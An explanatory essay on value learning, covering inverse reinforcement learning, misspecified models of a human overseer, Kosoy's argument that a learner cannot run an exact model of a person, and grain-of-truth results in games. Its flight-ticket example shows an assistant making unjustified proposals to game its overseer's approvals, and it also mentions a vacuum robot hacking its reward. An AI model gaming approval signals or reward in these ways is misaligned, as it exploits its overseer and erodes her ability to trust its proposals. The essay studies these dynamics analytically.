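# Why an AI cannot hold an exact model of its human overseer, and what value learning can still guarantee

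## Learning what a person wants from what they do

In value learning, an AI system works out what people want by observing them, instead of pursuing an objective that its designers wrote beforehand. The person it learns from, called the overseer, may demonstrate a task, choose between two options, correct the system, or try to switch it off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed value learning as a way to give human values to machines far more powerful than any person. Developers already routinely use a simple version to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on people's judgements about which of two answers is better.

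A system that learns what a person wants from what they do can only choose among the descriptions of a person it can represent. The real person may match none of them, in which case the system will base its conclusions about what the person wants on a description that is partly false.

### Why designers infer values instead of writing them down

In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward function is a numerical statement of how good each outcome or step is for the person, and designers have traditionally written it by hand. Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook has a cautionary case: a vacuum robot earns a reward each time it cleans up dirt, and its best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, indefinitely. (A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation.)

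Driving is harder to score than vacuuming. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists what a self-driving car's reward function has to combine into one number: progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear, the passengers' comfort, and effects on cyclists, pedestrians and the climate. The paper reviews 19 publications that trained driving systems by reinforcement learning. Most of the reward functions failed the first three of the paper's eight sanity checks, and on some of those checks all of them failed. One check requires only that when people agree one drive is better than another, the function ranks the two the same way. At least 13 of the 19 publications used rewards or penalties based on rules of thumb about how to drive, not just on the outcome. A penalty for changing lanes, for instance, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian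 who is behaving erratically.

Experts also misstate rewards in tasks much simpler than traffic. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 expert practitioners to write a reward function for a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many steps as possible not hungry, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. The function needs four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, yet 53% of the experts wrote functions whose best policy departed significantly from what they intended. For example, if being hungry but not thirsty scores at least as well as being fed, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever. The experts tended to treat reward as a grade for each step, whereas the algorithm adds the grades up. They were also trying to make the agent learn quickly, so the 53%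 probably overstates how often people fail when they only have to state a goal.

Ng and Russell proposed the alternative of inferring the reward function from behaviour in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). Abbeel and Ng developed this in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for tasks such as driving, where an expert can demonstrate the right trade-offs far more easily than describe them. They assume that the expert maximises a weighted sum of known features, and their algorithm searches for the weights.

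The reason to learn a driver's reward function instead of copying the driver is that a reward function carries over to new situations, at least in principle, while a policy is tied to the situation in which someone displayed it. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the pitfalls of inverse reinforcement learning, point out how hard it would be to improve a self-driving car by copying motorists from the 1930s. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell's description of the reward function as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

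### Hypotheses, priors and a grain of truth

Suppose an assistant orders lunch for Nadia, its overseer, from a canteen that serves soup and salad. It starts with three candidate descriptions of her: she takes soup with probability 80%, 50% or 20%, independently each day. These candidates are the assistant's hypothesis class. Its prior is the probability it assigns to each candidate before seeing any of her choices, say one third. Bayesian updating multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability of Nadia's actual choices under that candidate, then rescales the results to sum to one. If she takes soup three days running, the probability of that sequence is 0.512, 0.125 and 0.008 under the three candidates, so the assistant's probabilities for them become about 79%, 19% and 1%.

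If one of the three candidates is exactly true, the problem is realizable. Suppose instead that Nadia really takes soup on cold days and salad on warm ones. None of the candidates depends on the weather, so the problem is non-realizable. Observing more lunches will not change that, because updating only multiplies probabilities, and the weather rule's probability started at zero.

A prior has a grain of truth if it gives the true hypothesis any probability above zero. Suppose the designer had given the weather rule a probability of only one in a million. In a season with about as many cold days as warm ones, the rule's probability relative to the 50% candidate would have doubled with every lunch, and the rule would have overtaken that candidate by the nineteenth. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* credits Blackwell and Dubins with the general theorem that a learner whose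 prior has a grain of truth will eventually predict correctly what happens under the course of action it follows. Without a grain of truth, its predictions may never become correct. Designers cannot avoid this risk by including every hypothesis, because any workable class leaves most of them out.

### Running a model of behaviour backwards

The soup percentages describe what Nadia does. To order for her from a different menu, the assistant needs to know what she likes, and it can't learn that from watching her, however long it watches, without an assumption about how her tastes affect what she orders. This assumption is the behavioural model. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines it as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. Reward inference works backwards from the observed policy to a reward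 function that would have produced it.

The simplest behavioural model has people always choosing what is best for them. It copes badly with Nadia, because one soup then proves that soup is at least as good as salad, the next day's salad proves the reverse, and the assistant must conclude that she is exactly indifferent. Most methods therefore allow for error. The commonest way to do so is Boltzmann rationality, under which a person picks option $c$ from a set of options with probability

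$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c'} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

where $r(c)$ is the option's value to the person and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person follows that value. With two options, $a$ and $b$, the formula reduces to

$$P(a \mid r) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta\,(r(a) - r(b)))}$$

If soup is worth 1 more to Nadia than salad and $\beta$ is 1, she takes soup with probability $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, about 73%. At $\beta = 0$ she picks at random, and at $\beta = 3$ she takes soup about 95% of the time. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the formula approaches the model of the person who never errs.

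To run it backwards, give the assistant two hypotheses, that soup is worth 1 more than salad and that it is worth 1 less, with even odds and $\beta$ fixed at 1. Bayes' rule, in the form

$$P(r \mid c) \propto P(c \mid r)\, P(r)$$

says that one soup lunch raises the first hypothesis to 73%. Each further soup multiplies the odds by $e$, about 2.7, and each salad divides them by as much, so after three soups in a row the assistant is about 95% sure. Had the designer set $\beta$ to 3, a single bowl of soup would have been enough for that. The same lunch is strong or weak evidence depending on how careful a chooser the assistant presumes Nadia to be.

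The Boltzmann formula can be derived in several ways. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, trace it to models of how people tell similar stimuli apart and how they choose a means of transport. If random noise from a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, is added to the value of each option and the person takes the option with the highest total, the formula follows exactly. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive it for a person who settles for options that are good enough on average, by assuming that the person's behaviour is as random as that standard allows. Neither derivation is evidence that people behave this way. When an action has long-run consequences, the immediate value $r(c)$ is replaced by the total reward the person can expect after taking the action, which adds the assumption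 that people foresee those consequences.

The sum in the denominator runs over everything the person could have done instead, and for most behaviour nobody has listed those options. Jeon and colleagues include this list in their method. When someone switches a robot off, the options are presumably switching it off and doing nothing, so the robot should infer that stopping was worth more than what it was about to do. They note that a presumed list can be wrong, which distorts the inference.

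### The two-option formula in language-model training

Developers of chatbots use the two-option formula under an older name, the Bradley-Terry model. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it underlies the most common training objective for reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual pipeline. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good answers written by people. They then show raters two answers to the same prompt and record which one each rater prefers. In one example, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is, and the rater prefers "Cyril Ramaphosa", given with a reminder to check recent sources, to "Jacob Zuma". Developers fit the reward model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible under the formula, with $\beta$ fixed at 1. Finally,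 they train the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

The overseer here is a crowd of paid raters, and the arithmetic from the lunch example still applies. An answer that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of their comparisons. Adding ten points to every answer would leave all the predictions the same, so comparisons reveal only differences in reward, not its absolute level. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the formula a "useful approximation" of how people choose, while *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) says that people violate both of its main assumptions in practice.

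### Two ways for the overseer to fall outside the class

In most reward inference, the designer fixes one model of how people act on their reward functions and lets only the reward function vary. A real overseer may match none of the resulting candidates, either because their reward function is not among those considered or because they do not behave as the model assumes.

There may be no candidate that predicts the person's behaviour exactly. Suppose the canteen adds sandwiches, and Nadia takes soup over salad, salad over a sandwich, and a sandwich over soup, each 73% of the time. Under the formula with $\beta = 1$, each of these preferences is a value difference of 1. Soup is then 2 above the sandwich by way of salad but 1 below it directly, and no assignment of values to the three dishes can satisfy both. Skalse and Abate give a starker example, in which a learner's behavioural model only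 allows people who always act the same way in the same situation, and the learner then meets someone who varies. The data are impossible under every candidate, and what the learner does next depends on details of its algorithm that the theory leaves open.

The other possibility is that some candidate predicts the behaviour perfectly while the assumed link from values to behaviour is wrong. In the two-dish example, suppose Nadia prefers salad by 1 on the same scale, but takes soup on 73% of days because the soup counter is next to the door and she is usually in a hurry. The assistant's hypothesis that soup is worth 1 more than salad predicts her lunches as well as anything could. After a hundred lunches, 73 of them soup, the odds in favour of that hypothesis are about $10^{20}$ to one. But the hypothesis reverses her preference, so when the assistant orders a delivery to her desk, with no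 queue and no hurry, it will send the wrong dish. Having a grain of truth about her behaviour did not ensure that the assistant learned what she wanted.

In Skalse and Abate's notation, the learner assumes a link $f$ from reward to behaviour, while the person's real link is $g$. If the true reward function is $R$, the person's behaviour is $g(R)$, and the learner looks for a reward function $R'$ such that $f(R') = g(R)$. If none exists, the behaviour lies outside the class that $f$ can produce. If one exists, the fit is exact, but $R'$ can still differ from $R$.

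Ordinary ignorance and weakness of will can make people's actions a misleading guide to what they want. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed; a learner that assumes the person knew the opening hours will infer that they like walking. They also simulated a person, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and leaves it to the last. A perfectly rational agent would do the work on the first day or never, so a learner that assumed rationality plus random noise had become very confident by the sixth day that Alice did not care about the paper. When she finished it, the estimate jumped back to about where it had begun, because the learner could explain the whole sequence only as noise. A second learner could also consider that Alice gives too much weight to costs that fall today, a pattern known as hyperbolic discounting, and it never became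 confident that she did not care. Considering a wider class of models of Alice worked here, but Steinhardt and Evans knew which bias to add.

Steinhardt and Evans's hardest case is Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the harm or expects to relapse anyway. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behavior accurately across a wide range of circumstances, including ones that never arise. They argue that standard inverse reinforcement learning would not recover his true values even from unlimited data of this sort, and that people tell addiction from enjoyment by drawing on experience that is hard to write into a model. Anyone who thinks an assistant should not keep offering Bob cigarettes has already rejected the view, which some economists would defend, that his smoking is the best evidence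 of what he wants. Testing a learned model on choices it has not yet seen, the usual check, would not reveal the mistake, since its predictions about Bob are correct.

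## Why a learner cannot hold an exact model of a person as complex as itself

Steinhardt and Evans could repair the learner that misread Alice because they knew which bias to add. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, argues that no learner can hold an exact model of anything as complex as itself. If she is right, a designer who doesn't know which bias to add can't solve the problem by giving the learner candidate models so detailed that one matches the real person exactly. Even if the designer could write down a perfect description of the person, the learner would need too much computation to predict from it what the person would do.

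### The argument, step by step

Kosoy and her colleagues make the argument about a learner's environment, meaning everything outside the learner that affects what it observes. An overseer is part of that environment. For a single overseer, the argument goes like this:

1. To use a hypothesis, a learner has to work out what it predicts. If a candidate description of Nadia takes a century to produce a forecast of her lunch, the assistant can't compare the forecast with what she ate.
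2. The learner starts out not knowing what the person is like, so it has to weigh many hypotheses against each other.
3. Evaluating those hypotheses is part of the learner's own computation. Each of them therefore costs less to run than the learner as a whole, and usually far less.
4. A person costs about as much to run as the learner does. That is, any program that always behaved exactly as she does would need roughly all the computation the learner has.
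5. So none of the hypotheses that the learner can use is an exact description of the person.

Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, states that a forecaster always costs more to compute than any hypothesis it holds. She offers this as a remark, since the paper otherwise sets computational cost aside, but it is easy to see for a Bayesian learner. To forecast a choice $c$, the learner averages the forecasts of its hypotheses $h_1, h_2, \dots$, weighting each by its current probability $w_i$:

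$$P(c) = \sum_i w_i\, P(c \mid h_i)$$

Computed term by term, the sum costs as much as all the hypotheses together, plus the averaging.

A learner can consider many hypotheses without storing each one separately. A learner that considers every possible bias of a coin has infinitely many hypotheses, but it only needs to count heads and tails. A neural network in training holds one setting of its weights at a time and keeps adjusting it. These shortcuts reduce the resources needed to handle many hypotheses, but they don't let a learner run a single hypothesis that needs more resources than the learner has.

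*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* uses the term *irreflexivity* for this limit, which is that no agent can specify a hypothesis of greater computational complexity than itself. Computational complexity here means the amount of computation needed to run a hypothesis, which has little to do with how long the hypothesis takes to state. For example, the rule for perfect chess is short: choose the move that does best against the best replies, all the way to the end of the game. No computer can carry out that rule from the opening position. Likewise, "Nadia does whatever a complete simulation of her brain would do" is short and presumably true, but useless to an assistant that cannot run the simulation. So "specify" has to mean something like "state in a form the agent can run". adamShimi (2021) draws the same distinction in *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*. A learner may know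 the true hypothesis and still be in the non-realizable setting, if running that hypothesis takes more computation than the learner has.

The clearest example of something as complex as the learner is the learner itself. In an interview with Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast, Kosoy said that an agent "just is too big to fit into its own hypothesis space". In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor, extend the point to the real world. The world contains the agent and can also contain other agents more complex than it, so no hypothesis that the agent can easily compute describes the world perfectly. They conclude that the realizable setting is usually "only a toy model".

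That conclusion seems hard to avoid for the world as a whole. But an overseer is a tiny part of the world, and we would need to estimate whether simulating her takes as much computation as running the learner.

### How many simulated people fit in a computer

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) is Joseph Carlsmith's review of the evidence for the funder Open Philanthropy. He judged it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ operations per second would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, given the right software. He thought there was less than a 10% chance that more than $10^{21}$ would be needed.

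That figure is for matching what brains in general can do. Reproducing a particular brain probably takes more computation. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), estimated about $10^{18}$ operations per second for a simulation that tracks the firing of every neuron, and about $10^{22}$ for one that also tracks the electrical state inside each neuron.

We base the learner's budget on Nvidia's H100, a chip that AI companies have used widely. Nvidia rates it at about $10^{15}$ operations per second at the reduced precision common in AI work. In 2024, xAI opened a cluster of 100,000 H100s, which can perform at most about $10^{20}$ operations per second, and companies have built larger clusters since. The table shows how many candidate people each budget can simulate in real time.

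| What a candidate reproduces | Operations per second for one candidate | Candidates on one chip | Candidates on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ability at tasks (Carlsmith) | $10^{15}$ | 1 | 100,000 |
| The firing of every neuron (Sandberg and Bostrom) | $10^{18}$ | 0.001 | 100 |
| The electrical state inside each neuron (Sandberg and Bostrom) | $10^{22}$ | 0.0000001 | 0.01 |

The estimates for one candidate differ by a factor of ten million, so we can't tell from the table whether a large cluster could run even one exact model of a person. On Carlsmith's figure it could run many, but on the highest figure it would have only a hundredth of the capacity needed for one.

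However, even 100,000 candidates is a very short list. Picking one of them takes about 17 yes-or-no answers, since $2^{17}$ is about 131,000, so the whole cluster could represent only about 17 independent yes-or-no facts about the person. Holding one candidate for each of the roughly eight billion people alive would take 80,000 such clusters, and the overseer's exact description need not match that of anyone else alive.

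The real number would be even lower. If a candidate's behaviour is partly random, one run yields only one possible lunch, and the learner needs the probability of each lunch. With a hundred runs per candidate, the learner could estimate each probability to within about five percentage points, but the list would shrink from 100,000 candidates to 1,000. The learner also has to work out how the person would respond to each thing it might do, which takes more runs.

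### What a lifetime of speech can reveal

Suppose that computation were free. The learner would still have to find the right candidate from what it observes.

*Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé et al., 2019) reports that speakers of 17 languages convey an average of about 39 bits of information per second, where a bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. At that rate, a person who talked without a pause from birth to age 80, or about 2.5 billion seconds, would produce about $10^{11}$ bits. Someone who talked for two hours a day over the same 80 years would produce about $8 \times 10^9$.

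Carlsmith estimates that the brain has $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, the connections between neurons. If each synapse had just one yes-or-no setting that mattered, describing a brain would take at least $10^{14}$ bits. That is a thousand times what the nonstop talker produces and about 12,000 times what the ordinary one does.

There are only $2^n$ possible records of $n$ bits, so if a learner has more than $2^n$ candidate models of a person, and each determines exactly what she would say, at least two must produce the same record. With $2^{10^{14}}$ possible brains and $10^{11}$ bits of speech, an enormous number of candidates fit everything she ever said. Some of them may differ from her only in ways that would never affect her behavior. Others would behave like her in every situation she faced but differently in one she never faced, and the learner could not tell from her record which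 of these she was.

Still, the shortfall is easy to overstate, because brains have a great deal in common and a learner can know much of that in advance. It would only need to learn the settings that vary between people and affect behaviour, and nobody knows how many there are. If they made up fewer than one synapse in a thousand, a lifetime of uninterrupted speech would in principle be long enough to convey them. The learner could also watch the person, and a scan of all her synapses would supply the missing bits directly, though no existing scanner can do this for a living person.

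A learner that starts with the most basic facts about its overseer can't wait 80 years to learn the rest, and most of what people say isn't about themselves.

### Learning without simulating

A commenter on *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* doubted that a learner has to simulate its hypotheses, and gave a counterexample.

A graph is a set of points with lines between some pairs of them. A clique is a group of points in which every pair has a line, and an independent set is a group in which no pair does. Finding the size of the largest clique or the largest independent set in a graph is a standard example of a problem with no known efficient method.

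Suppose an unknown function assigns a number to every graph, and the learner has two hypotheses: the number is the size of either the largest clique or the largest independent set. The learner can't compute either number for a big, tangled graph, but it can choose which graphs to ask about. It draws five points with a line between every pair and asks for the number. If the answer is 5, the function measures cliques, and if it is 1, the function measures independent sets. The learner finds the right hypothesis with one question, without having to compute either number for a hard graph. The commenter concluded that the difficulty of learning must depend on the class of hypotheses as a whole, rather than on how hard each one is to compute.

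The reply beneath the post accepted the example but called it mostly immaterial. It said that, outside contrived cases, classes that a learner can feasibly learn rarely contain hypotheses that it can't feasibly evaluate. A real counterexample would need a class that people can specify in practice, that a learner can feasibly learn, and that contains an exact description of the real universe. The reply called it extremely implausible that anyone could find one. Designers use learning algorithms because they don't know much of what the system will need to know and can't write in the rest by hand, so the class has to be extremely broad and can include little prior information about what is true.

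This seems right for overseers. In the graph example, someone had already narrowed all possible functions to two and guaranteed that one of them was correct. If someone had also narrowed the possible descriptions of Nadia to two complete ones, the assistant could probably tell them apart with one good question, but narrowing them that far is the hard part.

The example also depends on what "learning" means. After its one question, the learner knows which function it is dealing with but still can't compute that function's value for a large graph. For prediction, it is in the position adamShimi describes, with a true hypothesis but too little compute to run it.

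The commenter does have a point that matters for value learning, though, because a learner may not need to predict everything a person does to find out one thing about her. If two candidate reward functions would lead her to answer a simple question differently, the learner can ask her that question. What it infers from her answer depends on how it thinks people's answers relate to what they want, so its behavioural model has to be right about at least that relationship.

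### Computers that outrun a brain

Kosoy grants that a computer could model a person. In her interview with Filan, she imagines a being with a computer so large that it can predict everything a person will do, which she says is possible in theory because brains obey the laws of physics. Judging by the table, computers may already have the raw speed for this. By Carlsmith's central figure, a cluster of 100,000 chips has the computing power of 100,000 brains.

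If so, the premise that simulating a person takes as much computation as running the learner is false for the largest machines, and the argument has to rest on the learner's need to weigh many hypotheses. This is a stronger basis, because the number of possible people grows much faster than computing power. A cluster ten times bigger lets the learner check ten times as many candidates, which settles only about three more yes-or-no facts. No realistic amount of hardware would let it check anything close to $2^{10^{14}}$ candidates.

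But training a large AI system starts with one setting of a network's weights and changes it little by little to fit the data better. In this way, a network can reach a good setting among far more possibilities than it could ever check. The need to weigh many hypotheses therefore doesn't rule out a good model of a person, but an exact one is very unlikely. Training stops at a setting that fits the record of what the overseer has said, and the speech estimate shows that this record fits many different people, however much computing power the learner has.

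Two practical points also favour the argument. A developer rarely gives a whole cluster to one overseer. If a cluster of $10^{20}$ operations per second serves a million people at once, each gets $10^{14}$, which is a tenth of a brain on Carlsmith's figure. And the overseer isn't the only thing the system has to model. It also has to deal with other people and, increasingly, with other AI systems as large as itself, so even a system that outruns its overseer will meet things in the world that it can't run. (An overseer who is also trying to predict the AI raises a further difficulty, which more computing power does not remove.)

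### Leaving the details to chance

Nadia's assistant doesn't need to know why she takes soup. The hypothesis that she takes it with probability 50% includes nothing about her neurons, yet under some conditions it is exactly true.

Suppose the weather decides whether she has soup for lunch, each day is equally likely to be cold or warm whatever the earlier days were, and the assistant can't observe the weather. Then nothing it can observe helps it predict her lunch. Given everything the assistant knows, the probability of soup really is 50%, so a class containing that hypothesis is realizable. An exact hypothesis in this sense only has to give the right probabilities for what the learner observes, without reproducing the causes.

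If someone gives the assistant a thermometer, the same hypothesis becomes false, because the right probability is now 100% on cold days and 0% on warm ones. Real weather comes in spells, so yesterday's lunch would be a clue to today's even without a thermometer. A hypothesis can treat something as random only if the learner has no evidence that bears on it.

An assistant with access to a person's life has evidence that bears on almost everything they do. Suppose it reads Nadia's messages, and a colleague writes to her that yesterday's soup made him ill. The probability that she takes soup falls by an amount that depends on whether she trusts him, whether she thinks he ate something else, and whether she remembers that he said the same thing last month and was wrong. To get the probability exactly right for every message she might receive, the hypothesis would have to reproduce how she understands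 messages. A probabilistic hypothesis therefore works well for a learner that sees very little, but less well as the learner sees more.

Kosoy's point about probabilities is more general. A learner that is unsure between several probabilistic hypotheses can average them, but the average is another probability distribution that the learner can compute. Every forecast it could make therefore takes little compute, and in that sense, as she told Filan, Bayesian agents have a "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". They give this belief a probability of one, but it is false of the real world. Her remedy lets a hypothesis make no prediction about some features of the world instead of assigning them probabilities.

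### Neural detail that makes no difference

The synapse count and the higher figures for simulating a brain both assume that fine biological detail matters, but much of it probably doesn't. A cell that fires a millisecond late will usually change nothing about what a person does. If a much simpler program would behave exactly as she does, the relevant figure is the least memory and computation any such program needs, not the amount her brain uses.

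There is a limit to how little compute that program could use. An exact model of Nadia has to match her in every situation, including when she does her job, learns Portuguese, or argues with her landlord. A program that can do all of this is as capable as a person, so it must use at least as much compute as the most efficient program with a person's abilities. Carlsmith's $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is an estimate of about that minimum, and it already leaves out most of the biology. A learner that is about as capable as a person and was built about as efficiently should use a similar amount of compute to the model, so it has no room to run even one exact model of her alongside everything else it does.

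This argument is plausible but unproven. It is hard to prove that no program can do a particular job with little compute, and nobody has proved it for modeling a person. Carlsmith's report estimates how much compute would probably suffice, so the true minimum could be much lower. If it were, a person would be easier to model than the argument assumes, though the same reduction would apply to the learner.

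The force of the argument also depends on how much of the person's life the learner has to cover. It has little force for an assistant that only orders Nadia's lunch. That assistant can ignore nearly everything about her brain, because a rule based on the weather, the menu and the length of the queue might describe her lunches almost perfectly. The argument has much more force for the kind of system Russell has in mind, which would act on people's values across their whole lives and in situations that nobody has met before. Neural detail that doesn't affect what someone has for lunch could determine what they do in an emergency.

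### Exactness and learnability

A learner whose prior includes an exact description of a person may still be unable to find it within anyone's lifetime. A grain of truth guarantees good predictions only eventually, and the wait is longer when the truth starts with a lower probability. The weather rule needed 19 doublings to make up for starting at one in a million. If the exact description of a person is one of $2^{10^{14}}$ equally likely candidates, the learner needs about $10^{14}$ doublings. At 39 bits per second, that would take around 80,000 years of uninterrupted talk.

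The graph example is the other way round. There the learner can find the true hypothesis at once and can't run it.

Kosoy originally argued that an exact model of the person is missing from the set of hypotheses a learner can run. This argument is strongest when the learner is no more powerful than the person and has to deal with most of her life, and it weakens as computers grow more powerful. A machine with far more computing power than a brain could perhaps run an exact model of one person, so the claim about exactness may be false for such a machine. More hardware doesn't remove the claim about learnability, which depends on how little a person's behaviour reveals compared with how many different people she might be. The weakness of this second claim is that nobody knows how many of the differences between brains affect what people do.

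Even if a learner got around both limits with an enormous computer and a complete scan of its overseer's brain, its model would be exact only at the time of the scan. People learn and forget things, so keeping the model exact would require giving it everything the overseer later saw, heard and felt.

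## When the overseer is also predicting the AI

An overseer's actions depend partly on what she expects the AI to do, so an exact model of her has to include her model of the AI. If she is also trying to predict the AI exactly, her model has to include the AI's model of her, and the nesting never ends. This problem remains even if the AI has enough computing power to run any model of her.

### Approving a ticket by guessing why the AI proposed it

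Suppose Nadia's assistant books her flights. Strikes cancel one flight in five. A refundable ticket costs €60 extra and saves her €200 if there is a strike, so it is worth buying when the chance of a strike is above 30%. A notice precedes every strike, and the assistant reads the notices but Nadia doesn't. When the assistant proposes a refundable ticket, Nadia approves or refuses. Its developers score it 1 for an approved proposal, −1 for a refused one, and 0 for no proposal.

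Nadia can't see what the assistant has read, so she has to guess why it is proposing the ticket:

1. If she thinks it proposes refundable tickets only after a strike notice, she approves every one.
2. An assistant that predicts this scores best by proposing one for every trip.
3. If she expects that, a proposal tells her nothing. The chance of a strike is still 20%, so she refuses.
4. An assistant that predicts her refusals scores best by proposing nothing.
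5. If she expects silence, a proposal is a surprise. She presumably concludes that there must be a notice and approves, which takes both of them back to step 2.

Neither of them has a reason to change if the assistant proposes a refundable ticket whenever there is a notice and on 7 in 12 of the other trips, and Nadia approves half of the proposals at random. In 100 trips the assistant then makes about 67 proposals, of which 20 are justified. That is exactly 30%, so Nadia has no reason to prefer approving to refusing. Since she approves half the time, the assistant gains nothing on average by proposing more or less often.

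Game theorists call such a pattern a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no party could do better by changing only their own strategy. It isn't a good outcome for Nadia, though, since on average she gains nothing from the assistant's access to strike notices. At a 30% chance of a strike, a refundable ticket costs her €60 and saves her €60 on average.

The regress arises even when the overseer and the AI want the same thing. Suppose a supplier is late and one phone call would fix it. Nadia and the assistant both want the call made exactly once, and each will make it if the other probably won't. So each has to predict what the other will do, which depends on what the other predicts.

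### What a grain of truth would guarantee

The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players whose initial beliefs contain a grain of truth about each other's strategies end up close to a Nash equilibrium. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) sets out the assumptions in full. The players repeat the same game forever and see all of each other's moves. Each knows their own payoffs but not the others', and always chooses what is best given their current beliefs. The players' predictions then become accurate, and because each player responds well to them, nobody can gain much by changing strategy.

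The flight example doesn't meet these assumptions, because Nadia doesn't see whether there was a notice when the assistant stayed silent. But the assumption about beliefs is the hardest to satisfy, even in simple games.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, illustrate a grain of truth with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some fixed round, or until someone defects, and will then defect forever. The best response to any such belief is a strategy of the same kind, so both players have a grain of truth.

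Suppose we add tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. The best response may no longer be in the class. For example, a player who has defected might do well to cooperate once, unprompted, in case the other is playing tit for tat and will return to cooperation, but no strategy in the enlarged class does this.

Adding the missing strategy may not be enough. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains that once a player considers a new strategy possible, their own best response may change to one that the other player's class lacks. Adding that response to the other player's class can change the other player's best response in turn. The classes stop growing only once they contain the best responses of players who expect each other's strategies to come from those classes.

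### Why such classes are rare

John Nachbar showed in 1997 that for many games no class of strategies can have four apparently reasonable properties at once. Wyeth and colleagues list them:

- Each player learns to predict the others.
- The class still contains a strategy after a simple modification, such as swapping two actions.
- For every strategy that randomises, the class contains a deterministic one that only ever picks actions to which the randomising one gives more than some fixed probability.
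- Each player always has a nearly best response available in the class.

The result covers repeated games in which no action is always at least as good as the alternatives and a player benefits from seeing the other's move before choosing.

Matching pennies is the standard example. Two players each put down a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If both play deterministically and have learned to predict each other, each will choose the winning side, but they can't both win. So at least one of them is predicting badly or not acting on the prediction.

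Both players can avoid this problem by randomising, but Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that this solution is fragile. A player who maximises expected reward has a reason to randomise only when two actions offer exactly the same amount. Foster and Young add a small random amount, drawn from a continuous range, to each payoff. Exact ties then have probability zero, so the players almost never randomise, and they fail to learn to predict each other. In the flight example, if Nadia thought approving was worth one cent more than refusing, she would approve every proposal and the equilibrium would no longer hold.

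These results show that two ideally rational learners can't in general learn to predict each other, even approximately, just by starting with a broad, sensible-looking set of hypotheses about each other. They don't rule out people and AI systems learning to predict each other approximately.

### Oracles that can answer questions about themselves

Wyeth and colleagues count 22 years between Kalai and Lehrer's theorem and the discovery of the first non-trivial class with a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues' solution gives all players access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs. A player can ask whether a given program, on a given input, will output 1 with probability greater than some number $p$. The program may itself consult the oracle.

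A program could ask the oracle whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 or 0 and then do the opposite, which would make either fixed answer false. The oracle avoids this paradox because it may answer at random when the true probability is exactly $p$. If it answers this program with a fair coin flip, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, so the random answer is allowed.

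A player can use the oracle to choose between two actions. Let $V(a)$ and $V(b)$ be their expected rewards, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The player builds a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{V(a) - V(b) + 1}{2}$$

and asks the oracle whether this is more than one half. If $a$ is better the answer is yes, and if $b$ is better it is no. If they tie, the oracle may randomise, and the player follows its answer. A player who follows this procedure can therefore randomise between tied actions, as equilibrium in matching pennies requires.

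Leike and colleagues' class contains every strategy that a program with access to the oracle can carry out, including all ordinary computable strategies and the best responses of Bayesian players whose beliefs cover the whole class. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, give the first full proof that the class meets Kalai and Lehrer's conditions. They also correct the 2016 paper's claim that the players must know that the others are Bayesian. Nachbar's theorem does not apply to the class because it lacks the third property on his list: some of its randomising strategies have no deterministic counterpart. Foster and Young's theorem does not apply because the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in value.

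No program can compute a reflective oracle, but for some of these oracles a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right answers. Nobody can tell when the guesses have settled, so this is far from a practical method.

A grain of truth is also not enough when the players don't know what game they are in. Leike and colleagues describe two Bayesian players who are playing matching pennies without knowing it. One repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always plays heads and so loses two rounds in three. The second player could win every round, but it is almost sure that changing its play would bring zero reward forever, so it never tries anything else. Leike and colleagues show that players will converge to near-best responses if they use Thompson sampling. A player using this method picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts on it for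 a while and then picks again. An AI with a human overseer would therefore sometimes act on an unlikely theory about her to see what she does, which its designers may not want.

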